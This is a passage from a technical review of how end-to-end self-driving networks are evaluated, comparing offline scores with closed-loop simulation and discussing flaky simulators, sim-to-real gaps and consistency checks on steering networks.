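Many of the recent methods that Yang and colleagues list have NAVSIM scores between 89 and 92. Three training runs of the same TransFuser network, differing only in their random starting values, scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4, so a lead of half a point may mean nothing. Yang and colleagues also describe methods that use the NAVSIM score as a reward during training. This can improve driving, but it can also raise the score by exploiting what the formula leaves out, such as how the network would recover from its own errors.

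In November 2026, Gao and colleagues compared six models on NAVSIM and on closed-loop benchmarks, and the rankings differed. DrivoR led on NAVSIM but came no higher than third on any closed-loop benchmark. On two of those benchmarks, the two models that had trained in closed loop took the top two places, so the other four could come no higher than third. Gao and colleagues did not calculate a rank correlation, because there were only six models and two had trained in the simulator used for one of the benchmarks.

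Failures from sideways errors were 2.5 to 3.8 times as common as front collisions in each of the four models without closed-loop training, and about equally common in the two models with it. One would expect this difference if networks trained only on recordings had not learned to correct their position. A test that scores a single four-second plan from the human's position can easily miss this weakness.

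*LaWanle* (2026) cites another closed-loop benchmark covering 28 kinds of safety-critical event. The best of 20 learned planners handled 62% of the cases, compared with 81% for a rule-based planner. Better offline scores did not reliably lead to better closed-loop performance.

### Larger models of the same design

The most encouraging evidence for offline testing comes from Waymo. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) describes a series of models that differ mainly in the amount of computation used to train them. The team adapted them to drive a simulated car among recorded and learned road users. As training computation *C* increased, both the offline loss and the number of closed-loop failures η fell along similar curves:

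$$\eta(C) = a\,C^{\,b} + K_\eta$$

The exponent *b* is negative, and *K*_η is the number of failures that would remain however much computation the team added. The Waymo team concludes that offline performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. It points out that studies with less favourable results compared different models.

Waymo's curves show that offline loss and closed-loop driving both improve as training computation increases. They do not show that, of two models trained with the same computation, the one with the lower loss drives better. This matters because, for Cowling's robot-arm policies, offline error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. The Waymo result can still help a developer decide whether to train a larger model, because the offline curve can indicate whether driving is likely to improve.

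*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar pattern when the amount of data increased instead. In closed-loop simulation, imitation-trained models collided and left the road less often, but the gains levelled off after about 20,000 scenes.

The 2025 CARLA study also used variants of one basic design, but most offline scores predicted their driving only moderately well. These variants differed in more than training time.

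## How far a simulator's verdict can be trusted

Some of the measured mismatch between offline and closed-loop tests may come from the simulator. The same scenario can pass on one run and fail on the next, two simulators can give different results for it, and a car that passes in simulation can fail on a physical track. Yet researchers who compare the two tests usually treat the simulator's verdict as correct and count every disagreement against the offline test.

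### What a wrong verdict does to the comparison

Suppose a perfect offline test runs on 1,000 scenarios and fails exactly the 100 in which a real car would leave its lane. The table shows how this test would look when compared with an imperfect simulator. The figures are calculated, not measured.

| Simulator error | Apparent misses | Apparent false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of all verdicts flip at random | 45 | 5 |
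| Too harsh: 5% of good drives fail | 45 | 0 |
| Too lenient: 5% of bad drives pass | 0 | 5 |

With random flips in the simulator's verdicts, 140 scenarios fail in the simulator, and the offline test passes 45 of them. The offline test would seem to miss 32% of failures, although it makes no mistakes. The effect is this large because good drives outnumber bad ones nine to one.

Random flips in the simulator's verdicts explain little of the mismatch that Ul Haq and colleagues found. Such flips would have turned some of the 76 offline failures into simulated passes, but only two of the 76 passed in simulation. The highest flip rate compatible with that count is about 9%, which would account for at most 18 of the 150 misses. A simulator that is always too harsh is harder to rule out, because it creates misses without false alarms. This is a possibility because the unit of the steering labels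 is uncertain, and a wrong conversion would have made every simulated car steer too sharply.

Chance also weakens correlations. If the offline score is perfectly reproducible and ρ is the correlation between two closed-loop runs of the same networks, then

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho}$$

If scores from repeated closed-loop runs correlate at ρ = 0.7, even a perfect offline score would have a correlation of only 0.84 with the score from a single run. Averaging four closed-loop runs would raise that limit to 0.95. Random errors weaken a correlation but do not reverse it, so they cannot explain why planners with better open-loop scores drove worse on nuPlan.

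### Different verdicts from the same scenario

A test is called flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others even though nothing has changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) found that flaky tests are common across several simulators and driving systems. They also trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests after only a few runs.

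In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin repeatedly ran a recent version of TransFuser on Bench2Drive, the set of 220 CARLA routes whose driving scores Wang and colleagues compared with NAVSIM. The verdict changed between runs on 96 of the routes (43.6%). Collisions with other vehicles were among the most affected results.

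The runs differed considerably within the first ten seconds. One likely cause is that CARLA's game engine, which handles physics and graphics, does many calculations in parallel and does not always finish them in the same order. The closed loop can then enlarge a tiny difference in position, just as it enlarges a small steering error.

In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. But the driving system was a small network that reads simulated laser distances instead of camera images, and the verdict depended on four requirements instead of eleven. The gap between 43.6% and 0.3% therefore can't be attributed to the simulators alone.

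The measured share of flaky tests depends on how many times the tester repeats each scenario, so even a lower figure for CARLA-style tests would not show that their verdicts are repeatable. If a car fails on one run in 20, two runs will reveal the flakiness about 10% of the time and ten runs about 40% of the time. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure, and that the team discarded them. Discarding them makes the remaining verdicts more repeatable, but it probably also removes borderline scenarios, where offline and closed-loop tests are most likely to disagree.

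Lane keeping on an empty road seems to be more stable. Before their main experiment, Sorokin and colleagues had three networks drive 16 roads ten times each in three simulators. The largest lane offset varied by less than 0.7 m between runs, and no car crossed the failure limit of 2.2 m. But a variation of 0.7 m could easily change a verdict under the one-metre limit that Ul Haq and colleagues used.

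The number of failures a test reports also depends on the rule for detecting them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated a CARLA study of MORLOT, a program that learns to cause driving failures by changing the traffic and weather. On a route with a left turn, a program that made random changes caused an average of 15.35 violations in four hours with the simulator's collision sensors on, but 5.50 with them off.

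The difference came mostly from recorded collisions with the car ahead, which fell from 9.20 to zero. Without the sensors, the software counted a collision only when the calculated distance between the cars reached zero, and in most crashes that distance stayed just above zero. When both methods used a working collision check, MORLOT averaged 16.35 violations and was not statistically significantly different from random changes, although it had appeared much better earlier.

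### The same test in two simulators

Repeating a test in one simulator cannot reveal an error that occurs on every run. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) looked for such errors by running the same scenarios in two commercial simulators, PreScan (which Ul Haq and colleagues used) and Pro-SiVIC. They tested a system that warns the driver about pedestrians. In every scenario, a car drives along a straight street and one pedestrian crosses from the right. The team removed buildings and shadows to make the two scenes as similar as possible.

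A search algorithm generated 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator by varying the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. A scenario counted as a violation if the car hit or nearly hit a pedestrian the system had not detected. The team then ran each scenario in the other simulator.

| Generated in | Violations that recurred | Other scenarios that again had no violation | Same verdict overall |
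|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 78 of 229 | 133 of 171 | 53% |
| Pro-SiVIC | 212 of 236 | 164 of 164 | 94% |

Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, the system detected the pedestrian. The only pattern that held in both simulators was that the system failed when the car drove at 72 km/h or more.

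The size of the disagreement is surprising because a warning system, unlike a driving network, does not move the car, so there was no feedback to enlarge small differences between the simulators.

Most of the failures found in Pro-SiVIC also occurred in PreScan, but most of those found in PreScan did not occur in Pro-SiVIC. This would happen if the system failed more easily in PreScan. The result doesn't apply directly to steering, but it is a reason to check the 150 misses in a second simulator.

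### Letting simulators vote

Sorokin and colleagues built the second opinion into the search for failures. Their method, MultiSim, works like this:

1. Generate random roads, each described by the angles and lengths of its segments.
2. Let the network drive each road in two simulators, and record the largest lane offset in each.
3. Favour roads where both offsets are large and close to each other, and which differ from roads already tried. Combine and alter these roads to make new ones.
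4. Repeat until the time runs out, then keep only the roads on which the car failed in both simulators.

To check the results, the team reran each failure in a sample five times in a third simulator that the search had not used. A failure counted as valid only if the car failed on all five runs. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid. When the search used one simulator and the team checked the failures in the other two, 47% were valid. The figure was 65% for an older method that searches separately in two simulators and then merges the results.

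The 47% figure matters most for comparisons with offline testing, because most of those comparisons use one simulator. It probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary scenarios, since a search for failures also finds failures peculiar to its simulator. Part of MultiSim's advantage is built in, because its failures have already passed one of the two cross-checks.

Results varied widely around the average, depending on the network and the pair of simulators. When the search used BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of failures were valid for DAVE-2, a network design from NVIDIA, but only 26% were valid for TCP, a network that combines the camera image with a planned path. With BeamNG and Udacity, 55% were valid for DAVE-2 and 80% for TCP.

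The third simulator, Udacity, may partly explain the 99%. Sorokin and colleagues observed that its car steers less effectively than the cars in the other two. A simulator whose car steers poorly in bends will confirm most failures on bends, whether or not the network is at fault. TCP steers harder in bends than the other networks, which could have compensated for the car's weaker steering and led to fewer confirmed failures.

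Requiring two simulators to agree on a failure also means overlooking more real failures. If each simulator fails 10% of good drives and their errors are independent, only 1% of good drives fail in both. But if each also overlooks 20% of real failures, requiring agreement overlooks 36%. This suits a developer who wants a list of faults worth repairing, but in a comparison with an offline test, it would hide some real failures that the offline test missed. Requiring all five runs to fail hides more, since a car with an 80% chance of leaving its lane on each run does so on all five only about a third of the time.

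### From the simulator to a physical car

Agreement among simulators is weak evidence if they all leave out the same features of real driving. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a simulated Donkey Car with the physical one on the track they later used for the replication. They matched the camera settings, frame rate and track colours, and trained three network designs separately for the simulated and physical cars. All six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the road.

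The distributions of the networks' steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the simulator and the physical car, but the distributions of the cars' positions on the road differed. The physical car followed a less smooth path and corrected its steering more often. Someone who compared only the networks' outputs would have concluded that the simulator was faithful.

The team then altered the camera images during driving, using 19 corruptions at five strengths. They ran one lap in each setting for each of the 285 resulting combinations of network and corruption.

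| Result of the lap | Simulation | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the road | 88 | 79 |
| Left the road and returned | 45 | 15 |
| Left the road for good | 152 | 191 |

The physical and simulated cars failed a similar number of times in total, but the simulated car recovered three times as often. The two cars received the same severity score in 165 cases (58%). The physical car did worse in 76 cases and the simulated car in 44. The score also depends on where on the track the car failed, so the two cars' pass or fail verdicts must have matched in more than 58% of cases.

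The physical car failed 25 (29%) of the 86 tests that the simulated car passed. When offline testing is compared with simulation, passes like these could hide failures that offline testing missed, or make failures it correctly detected look like false alarms.

The simulator accounts for only part of the gap, because the two cars also ran different networks, each trained separately. Each combination was run for only one lap in each setting, so it is unclear how often the physical car's result would have changed on a repeat lap.

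### Rendered images and scripted traffic

Rendered images can make a simulator's verdict too harsh or too lenient. Chauffeur, trained on real video, made larger errors on PreScan's images, which would produce false failures. Real cameras pick up noise and sudden changes of light that rendered images lack, so a network that would fail because of them can pass in simulation.

*Mind the Gap!* found that ordinary corruptions tended to do more harm on the physical car, while patterns designed to mislead the network did more harm in simulation. In 36 tests with such patterns, the effect was more severe in simulation 16 times, equally severe 20 times, and never worse on the physical car. The team suggests that the simulator's clean, predictable pixels are easier to attack.

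Traffic causes a different kind of error, because in many tests built from recordings, other cars repeat their recorded movements. Suppose a car follows 15 m behind the test car, both at 10 m/s, and the network brakes at 3 m/s² where the human driver had kept going. The recorded car does not react and hits the test car after 3.2 seconds. A real driver would probably have braked, so the crash is a false failure. NAVSIM avoids this by counting only collisions that the test car causes. Recorded traffic can also make a test too easy. A driver who gave way to the human will also give way to the test car, even if it arrives later and does not have right of way.

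### Spending simulations sparingly

More runs and more simulators would reduce these errors, but they would add time to tests that are already slow. One PreScan scenario took Ul Haq and colleagues up to 20 or 30 minutes. In an offline test, a network that needs 24 milliseconds per frame, like the one on Tampuu's model car, can process all 5,614 Udacity test frames in just over two minutes. Running 90 scenarios five times in each of two simulators, at 25 minutes a run, would take 375 hours.

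A surrogate model predicts the result of a test that would take much longer to run. Sorokin and colleagues trained one to predict from a road's shape whether BeamNG and Donkey would give different verdicts on it. For DAVE-2, the surrogate was a random forest trained on 580 roads where the simulators had agreed and 572 where they had not. During a search, MultiSim skips any road with a predicted probability of disagreement above 70% and spends the time on other roads.

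| Network | Valid failures per search, without surrogate | With surrogate | Share of failures that were valid, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 99% | 93% |
| ViT | 15.5 | 15.8 | 98% | 98% |
| TCP | 4.1 | 8.3 | 26% | 44% |

The team reports an average gain of 38% in valid failures. Almost all of it comes from TCP, where valid failures doubled from a low base, in only six searches with widely varying results. The gains for the other networks, 10% and 2%, are small and don't account for the time spent producing the training data, which came from ten earlier searches. For DAVE-2, those searches took six hours each, or about 60 hours in total.

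Most of the roads that the surrogate skipped for DAVE-2 were borderline, between clear passes and clear failures. Skipping them suits a search for reliable failures. Someone measuring how often offline and closed-loop verdicts differ would do better to use the surrogate's prediction to pick out borderline roads for repeat runs, and run the clear cases only once.

*Mind the Gap!* applies a similar idea to physical tests. The team measured each network's uncertainty in simulation with dropout, as Aich and colleagues later did for their offline score. From the 86 tests that the simulated car had passed, they selected the 42 with above-median uncertainty for the physical track. These included 21 of the 25 physical failures, while a random selection of the same size would have included about 12.

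In all four missed failures, the car left the road for good. Stocco and colleagues describe them as 5% of the tests, but they were 19% of the failures of that kind. The reported saving of almost 13 hours is too high, because skipping 44 tests at the stated five minutes each saves less than four hours.

### What companies do

Companies use both recordings and simulation. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one testing expert at each of nine companies in six countries. The experts described replaying recorded drives, turning them into simulated scenarios, and testing with progressively more of the real system: first the software alone, then the vehicle's computer, then the whole vehicle on a proving ground and on public roads. The order is not fixed, and teams return to simulation when the software changes.

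They also judge a simulator by its purpose. One that is good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception, which depends on shadows, reflections and the behaviour of sensors. An interviewee pointed out that most simulations also leave out the effects of compression. Engineers often compress a network to fit the vehicle's computer, and the compressed version may behave differently from the one they tested.

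None of the companies had a universal threshold for when testing was sufficient. They judged this by combining requirements, measures of coverage, distance driven and engineering judgement. Most interviewees were existing contacts of the research team, so the sample may not be typical. The study also did not measure how often recorded-data and simulation tests disagreed.

The available scenarios still limited closed-loop testing at one large carmaker. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, presented 17 research methods to 21 of its practitioners. Many of the company's scenarios were still based on recordings that engineers could not fully search or modify, and its tools did not yet support arbitrary simulation on a large scale, so it could not immediately use some methods that generate thousands of new scenarios. The company was working towards tests in which other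 traffic reacts to the car.

Simulators that reconstruct real drives partly address this problem, because they can give a camera-based network images of a recorded street from positions the original car never occupied. Cao and colleagues used such images for testing, and comma.ai used them for training.

Reconstruction improves the images, but the simulator still needs separate models of how the car moves and how other drivers react. The interviewees mentioned Gaussian splatting as a way to make simulation more realistic but said that materials, reflections and objects that change shape remain difficult. At the carmaker, five practitioners rated the importance of 12 open questions about testing. The question of how to establish the credibility of simulators, including reconstructed ones, scored 4.2 out of 5. Only two questions scored higher, both about how to test end-to-end systems.

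## What consistency checks can show about a controller

A consistency check needs neither a simulator nor reference angles, so developers can use one to test a network on snow that nobody drove through. But it only compares outputs with each other, and a car can leave its lane while all the outputs agree.

### How the checks work on steering networks

*DeepTest* applies nine kinds of change to recorded frames, including dimmer light, blur, fog, rain, and small shifts and rotations. Ideally the steering angle would stay the same. Because a car tolerates small variations, the team used a looser relation. If θᵢ is the human driver's angle on frame *i* and θ̂ᵢ′ is the network's angle on the altered frame, the network passes when

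$$(\theta_i - \hat{\theta}_i')^2 \le \lambda\,\text{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$$

MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered frames, and λ sets the tolerance. This check needs labels, since the human's angle is on both sides of the formula. It is also more lenient towards less accurate networks, because the tolerance grows with the network's error.

The size of the tolerance is unclear. *DeepTest* gives Chauffeur's mean squared error as 0.06, on a scale where 1 stands for 25°. With λ set to 5, that allows an error of 13.7°. But Chauffeur's published competition score was a *root* mean square error of 0.058, so the 0.06 may be a mislabelled root mean square error, in which case the correct tolerance would be 3.4°.

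With λ at 5, the team reported 6,339 violations across three networks. They looked through the images and judged 130 (2%) to be harmless. Of the total, 4,112 came from one network, Rambo, in fog. The count also depends heavily on λ. For simple changes such as blur and brightness, it falls from 23,391 at λ = 1 to 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10.

Some changes, such as a large rotation, alter the correct steering angle. To exclude them, the team counted simple changes only if the network's overall error stayed close to its original value. This filter also removes any change that makes the network steer badly on most frames, even though a developer would want to know about that fault.

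The rain in *DeepTest* is little more than lines drawn over a picture. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, generated more realistic weather. They trained an image-translation network on sunny Udacity frames and on frames from YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain, so that it could redraw a sunny frame in either kind of weather. They then counted the frames on which a steering network's angle changed by more than a bound ε:

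$$\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\left[\,|\hat{\theta}_i - \hat{\theta}_i'| > \varepsilon\,\right]$$

This check needs no labels. The table gives the counts, from two Udacity recordings with 20,826 frames in total.

| Weather and network | More than 10° | More than 20° | More than 30° | More than 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow, Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
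| Snow, Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain, Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain, Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain, Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Autumn's results in rain are suspicious because every violation was a steering change of at least 40°, which is most of the way from full left to full right if the steering range is 25° to either side. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. The test images may be the cause instead. Autumn calculates the apparent motion between consecutive frames, but the translation network redraws each frame separately, so any texture that flickers between frames would look like motion.

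*DeepXplore* compares three driving networks with each other, all variants of NVIDIA's DAVE-2 design trained on the same Udacity data. The search starts from a frame on which their outputs agree, picks one network, and adjusts the image step by step to push that network's output away from the others'. It also tries to activate parts of the networks that earlier tests left inactive. Constraints keep the image plausible. For example, the search may be limited to brightening or darkening the whole frame, or to covering part of it with a black rectangle.

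From 2,000 starting frames, the search found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each network, typically finding the first in about half a second. These results show how easily a search can find disagreements, not how often the networks would disagree in ordinary driving.

All three papers counted violations on individual frames, and none let a network drive. Any crashes they mention are inferred from a steering angle on a single image.

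### From labelled error to label-free checks

The main comparisons of offline and closed-loop testing, by Ul Haq and colleagues and by Stocco and colleagues, measured error against a reference angle. They did not test whether violations of a consistency relation predict lane departures, so applying their findings to consistency checks, which use no labels, requires separate justification.

The street test with a Volkswagen Passat comes closest to direct evidence. It needed no reference angle and found a moderate correlation between changes in steering and failures. But it compared corruptions on one network, and does not show whether a network that passes a consistency check can keep its lane.

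The lane-keeping model helps explain what a pass means. On a frame with lane offset *y* and heading ψ, the network outputs *b* − *ky* − *h*ψ. Suppose that fog changes its bias and corrections to *b*′, *k*′ and *h*′. The check then measures

$$\hat{\delta}' - \hat{\delta} = (b' - b) - (k' - k)\,y - (h' - h)\,\psi$$

On centred frames, only *b*′ − *b* is left, so the check can show that fog changes the bias, but not how large the bias was without fog. It also shows nothing about the corrections.

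For example, suppose fog hides the lane edges and reduces *k* from 2° to 0.5° per metre, while the bias stays at 1°. When the network drives, the car settles 2 m off centre instead of 0.5 m, but the network's output on centred frames does not change. If the human driver wandered up to 20 cm from the centre, the largest change on any frame would be 0.3°, far below 10°, the strictest bound that Zhang and colleagues used. That bound is four times the limit at which Ul Haq and colleagues failed a network. A steady, uncorrected shift of 9° would pass, although it would take the model car 1.5 m off centre in less than a second.

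In the extreme case, a network that always steers straight ahead passes every invariance check, because changes in weather, light or camera noise never alter its output. On a bend with a radius of 100 m, it is 1.5 m off centre after 17 m, or about two seconds at 30 km/h. The formula from *DeepTest* might catch this network because it includes the human's steering angle, but the network's large error on the original frames would also raise the tolerance. With λ at 5, the network would fail only where the human's steering angle was more than about 2.2 times its root mean square.

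Nobody would release a network that ignores the road, but ordinary imitation training can produce a milder version. Such a network follows bends in the recordings but has learned little about returning to the centre of the lane. A labelled test on recordings of good driving also misses this fault, and in the study by Ul Haq and colleagues, passing an offline test made closed-loop failure only slightly less likely. An invariance check on the same frames reveals even less, because it cannot measure the network's bias. However, it can cover weather for which there are no recordings.

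A violation is also weak evidence of bad driving. With the strong correction (*k* of 2° per metre, *h* of 0.6), the model car drifts less than 10 cm after a 10° error on one frame before coming back. The published counts do not distinguish a thousand violations in a row, which could easily be dangerous, from a thousand scattered through an hour of driving, which might have no effect.

The violation counts also don't match what little is known about how these networks drive. Autumn had more than twice as many violations as Chauffeur in generated snow and seven times as many in rain. In the simulator, the two networks failed almost equally often, in 76 and 72 of the 90 scenarios. The conditions were different, so this is only a hint that violation counts may not be a reliable way to rank networks.

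### When all the networks share a fault

A differential check can find a fault only if at least one of the networks being compared lacks it. *DeepXplore* acknowledges this limitation but describes it as minor, because most networks are built and trained independently and are therefore unlikely to all make the same mistake.

Comparing networks can expose accidental faults because several networks are unlikely to share the same one. If each of three networks independently has a 10% chance of some fault, all three have it in one case out of 1,000. But a failure to steer back towards the lane centre comes from the training data. Three networks trained on the same recordings of centred driving are likely to share that failure, and the driving networks in this experiment were trained on the same data.

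The experiments also show that disagreements between networks become harder to find as the networks' training becomes more alike. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the search took 257 steps on average to find a disagreement when the training sets differed by 10,000 of 60,000 examples. It took 616 steps when they differed by 100 examples, and found nothing within the limit of 1,000 steps when they differed by one. Networks may therefore agree because they are right, or only because they learned from the same examples.

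Majority voting could make this worse. In another experiment with digits, *DeepXplore* labelled new images by majority vote among the networks and used these labels for retraining. Suppose a developer did the same with three steering networks, only one of which had learned to steer back to the centre. On a frame taken one metre off centre, the other two would outvote it, and retraining would teach it to stop correcting.

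### Relations that test the correction

A consistency check doesn't have to require that the output stay the same when the input changes. Zhang and colleagues define a relation as a change to the input together with the change it should cause in the output, and give the example sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*). For a steering network, the tester could move the camera sideways and require the network to steer back, or mirror the frame and require the opposite steering angle.

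In the lane-keeping model, these two relations measure exactly what invariance checks miss. If the camera moves a distance *s* to the left, the output should change by

$$\hat{\delta}_{\text{shifted}} - \hat{\delta} = -k\,s$$

The bias cancels out, leaving the correction *k*. Turning the camera instead of moving it gives *h* in the same way. Mirroring a frame reverses the signs of *y* and ψ, so adding the two outputs gives

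$$\hat{\delta}_{\text{mirrored}} + \hat{\delta} = (b + ky + h\psi) + (b - ky - h\psi) = 2b$$

This time the corrections cancel out, leaving the bias. Neither calculation uses a human's steering angle. Dividing *b* by *k* predicts where the car will settle on a straight road. The table gives the results of both relations for five networks, calculated from the model rather than measured in any study.

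| Network | Camera moved 0.5 m left | Bias from the mirrored frame | Result when driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° bias, strong correction | Steers 1° further right | 1° | Settles 0.5 m off centre |
| 1° bias, weak correction | Steers 0.25° further right | 1° | Settles 2 m off centre |
| 1° bias, no correction | No change | 1° | Leaves the lane in 2.6 seconds |
| Always steers straight | No change | 0° | Leaves the lane at the first bend |
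| No bias, steers away from the centre | Steers 0.25° further left | 0° | Leaves the lane after any small disturbance |

All five controllers would pass a check that requires the steering angle to stay the same in dimmer light, provided that the light did not affect their bias or correction. Moving the camera reveals the faults in the last three and shows that the second corrects only weakly. Two of the worst controllers would pass if the mirror relation were the only check.

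So the reply succeeds, at least in the model, because the tester has put knowledge about driving into the relation. Someone has to decide that a response of 1° is enough and 0.25° is too little, and that decision depends on the bias, the lane width and how the car moves.

A check based on the wrong relation can penalise good driving. *DeepTest* slides whole images by 10 to 100 pixels and requires the steering angle to stay close to the original human angle. Sliding an image sideways is roughly the same as turning the camera. In an image 640 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, 50 pixels correspond to about 5°, so a network with *h* of 0.6 would change its steering by 3°. That is the right response to the shifted image, but it uses up most of a 3.4° tolerance, while a network that made no correction would pass easily.

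A sideways move is harder to simulate in camera images than a turn, because nearby objects shift more than distant ones. Side cameras or a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene can supply the shifted views. Mirroring an image is easy, but on a public road it puts the car on the wrong side and swaps the lane markings. A network that has correctly learned to keep right could then fail the mirror test, so the test suits a symmetrical track much better than a street.

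Even well-chosen relations leave gaps:

- **Bends.** A network could respond correctly to its offset and heading but ignore the curve of the road. It would satisfy both relations. With the strong correction and no bias, the model car would settle about 0.8 m off centre on a bend with a radius of 100 m, and just over 1.5 m off on one of 50 m.
- **Delay.** The measured *k* and *h* are the same however long the network takes to respond, although a long delay can make even a strongly correcting car unstable.
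- **Untested positions.** A response measured at 0.5 m need not continue at 1.5 m, where the training data may contain nothing.
- **Other traffic.** Neither relation tests whether the car brakes for a pedestrian or how the driver behind reacts.

Testers could fill some of these gaps by adding more relations, for example by sampling many offsets and bends, but at some point it becomes simpler to run the network in closed-loop simulation.

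### Altering the images while the network drives

Testers can apply the same image changes during a closed-loop test. They don't need to compare steering angles there, because the car's position shows whether the change mattered.

For *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi and colleagues did this in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. They trained a version of DAVE-2 in each to control both steering and speed. Without altered images, both versions completed all ten test roads. The team then ran each kind of change at five strengths on every road, which makes 50 drives per change in each simulator. A drive failed if the car left the road or took more than 200 seconds. For the successful drives, the team also calculated jitter, which measures how quickly the car's lane offset changed. These are some of the results:

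| Image change | Success, Udacity | Jitter, Udacity | Success, Donkey Car | Jitter, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.8% | 100% | 2.5% |
| Zigzag lines | 100% | 17.4% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 86% | 44.8% | 98% | 9.4% |
| Higher colour saturation | 68% | 22.4% | 46% | 6.2% |
| Snow | 30% | 13.8% | 96% | 10.2% |
| False colours | 24% | 14.4% | 82% | 12.4% |
| Shifted image | 20% | 22.2% | 64% | 11.4% |

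Zigzag lines made the Udacity car six times as unsteady but never caused a failure. The network's steering had evidently changed, so a strict frame-by-frame check would probably have reported many violations. Gaussian noise produced far more jitter than false colours did, yet far fewer failures. (Jitter leaves out the failed drives, which may have been the least steady.)

With higher saturation, all 27 failures in the Donkey Car simulator were cars running out of time rather than leaving the road. A check on steering angles alone would have missed the cause.

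The result for shifted images may be a sign of a good network, although it looks like the clearest sign of a weak one. If the shift was sideways, it acted like a camera always turned to one side. A network that corrects its heading will then drive off centre until the picture looks right. With *k* of 2° per metre, *h* of 0.6 and a 5° turn, the model car settles 1.5 m off centre, while an unbiased network with no correction carries on down the middle of a straight road. The team left shifted images out of its tests of a road-segmentation network because the correct answer would have had to shift with the image, and the same objection applies to steering.

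The success rates also differ greatly between simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite the way the cars move as a reason, since Udacity models wheel friction and Donkey Car uses a simpler calculation. The networks were also trained separately, so the table cannot show how much each difference contributed.

The team then trained the Udacity network further on altered images, which raised its success rate in simulated fog from 14% to 57%. During the extra drives, an automated controller recorded the correct steering for wherever the network had taken the car, as DAgger does, so the network may have learned to recover from its own errors as well as to ignore the changes to the images. Its success rate in clear weather also rose, from 64% to 78%, which fits that explanation, although practice on new roads could have had the same effect.

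Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, generated more varied conditions. Diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, can turn a simulated road into a desert or a dust storm, but they take seconds per image. The team worked around this in four steps:

1. A diffusion model redraws simulator images in a new condition, using one of three methods.
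2. A validator compares the shape of the road before and after, and rejects images in which it has changed too much.
3. A faster network learns to imitate the diffusion model's changes.
4. The faster network redraws each camera image during the drive, while the simulator continues to calculate the car's motion from the original scene.

Four lane-keeping networks each drove in nine conditions with each of the three methods, for 108 drives. The networks failed 600 times, about 20 times as often as in the simulator's own weather and lighting. The generated conditions caused failures in up to 87.5% of the track's sectors, compared with at most 17.5% for the simulator's own conditions.

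The number of failures depended heavily on how the team made the images. One method edits the whole picture according to a written instruction, while another repaints only the background and leaves the road untouched. In dust storm, forest and night conditions, DAVE-2 failed 74 times with the first method and 10 times with the second. In autumn, desert and winter conditions, it failed 29 times with the first method and never with the second. People also rated the fully edited images as less realistic. Some of the 600 failures may therefore be due more to the image generator than to the driving conditions.

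The validator reduces this problem but does not remove it. Baresi and colleagues report that its wrong acceptances made up 3% of all the images, both accepted and rejected, in a survey of human judges. Of the 51 images it accepted, people thought three (6%) showed a different road. A few such frames scattered through a drive would have little effect, but several in a row could make a good network drive off the road.

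DAVE-2's steering was smoother than normal in many of the conditions where it failed. In the fully edited autumn, desert and winter scenes, its steering changed 0.61 times as abruptly as usual, while its average distance from the lane centre rose by 62%. The network probably responded more weakly to the road, much as it would with a lower *k*. In the other study, by contrast, zigzag lines made the car less steady, but it stayed on the road. A check for sudden changes in steering would therefore be more likely to flag the harmless zigzag case than DAVE-2's failures.

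### Relations between whole drives

A tester can also compare two complete drives instead of two frames. For example, the tester might require the largest lane offset in fog to be at most 0.3 m greater than in clear weather. Unlike a check on frames, this covers the whole control loop. When fog reduces the steering correction from 2° to 0.5° per metre, the steering angles on recorded frames barely change, but the largest offset grows by 1.5 m.

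Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, use relations of this kind to compare two versions of a driving system. Their method, CoCoMagic, looks for scenarios in which one version violates a relation much more severely than the other. It works roughly like this:

1. Start with one group of scenarios, taken from earlier drives, and one group of changes, such as different weather or an added pedestrian.
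2. Combine a scenario with a change, and run both versions of the system with and without the change.
3. Score the combination by how much the two versions differ in their violations, with a penalty for scenarios unlike those the system normally encounters.
4. Keep the best scenarios and the best changes, vary them, and repeat.

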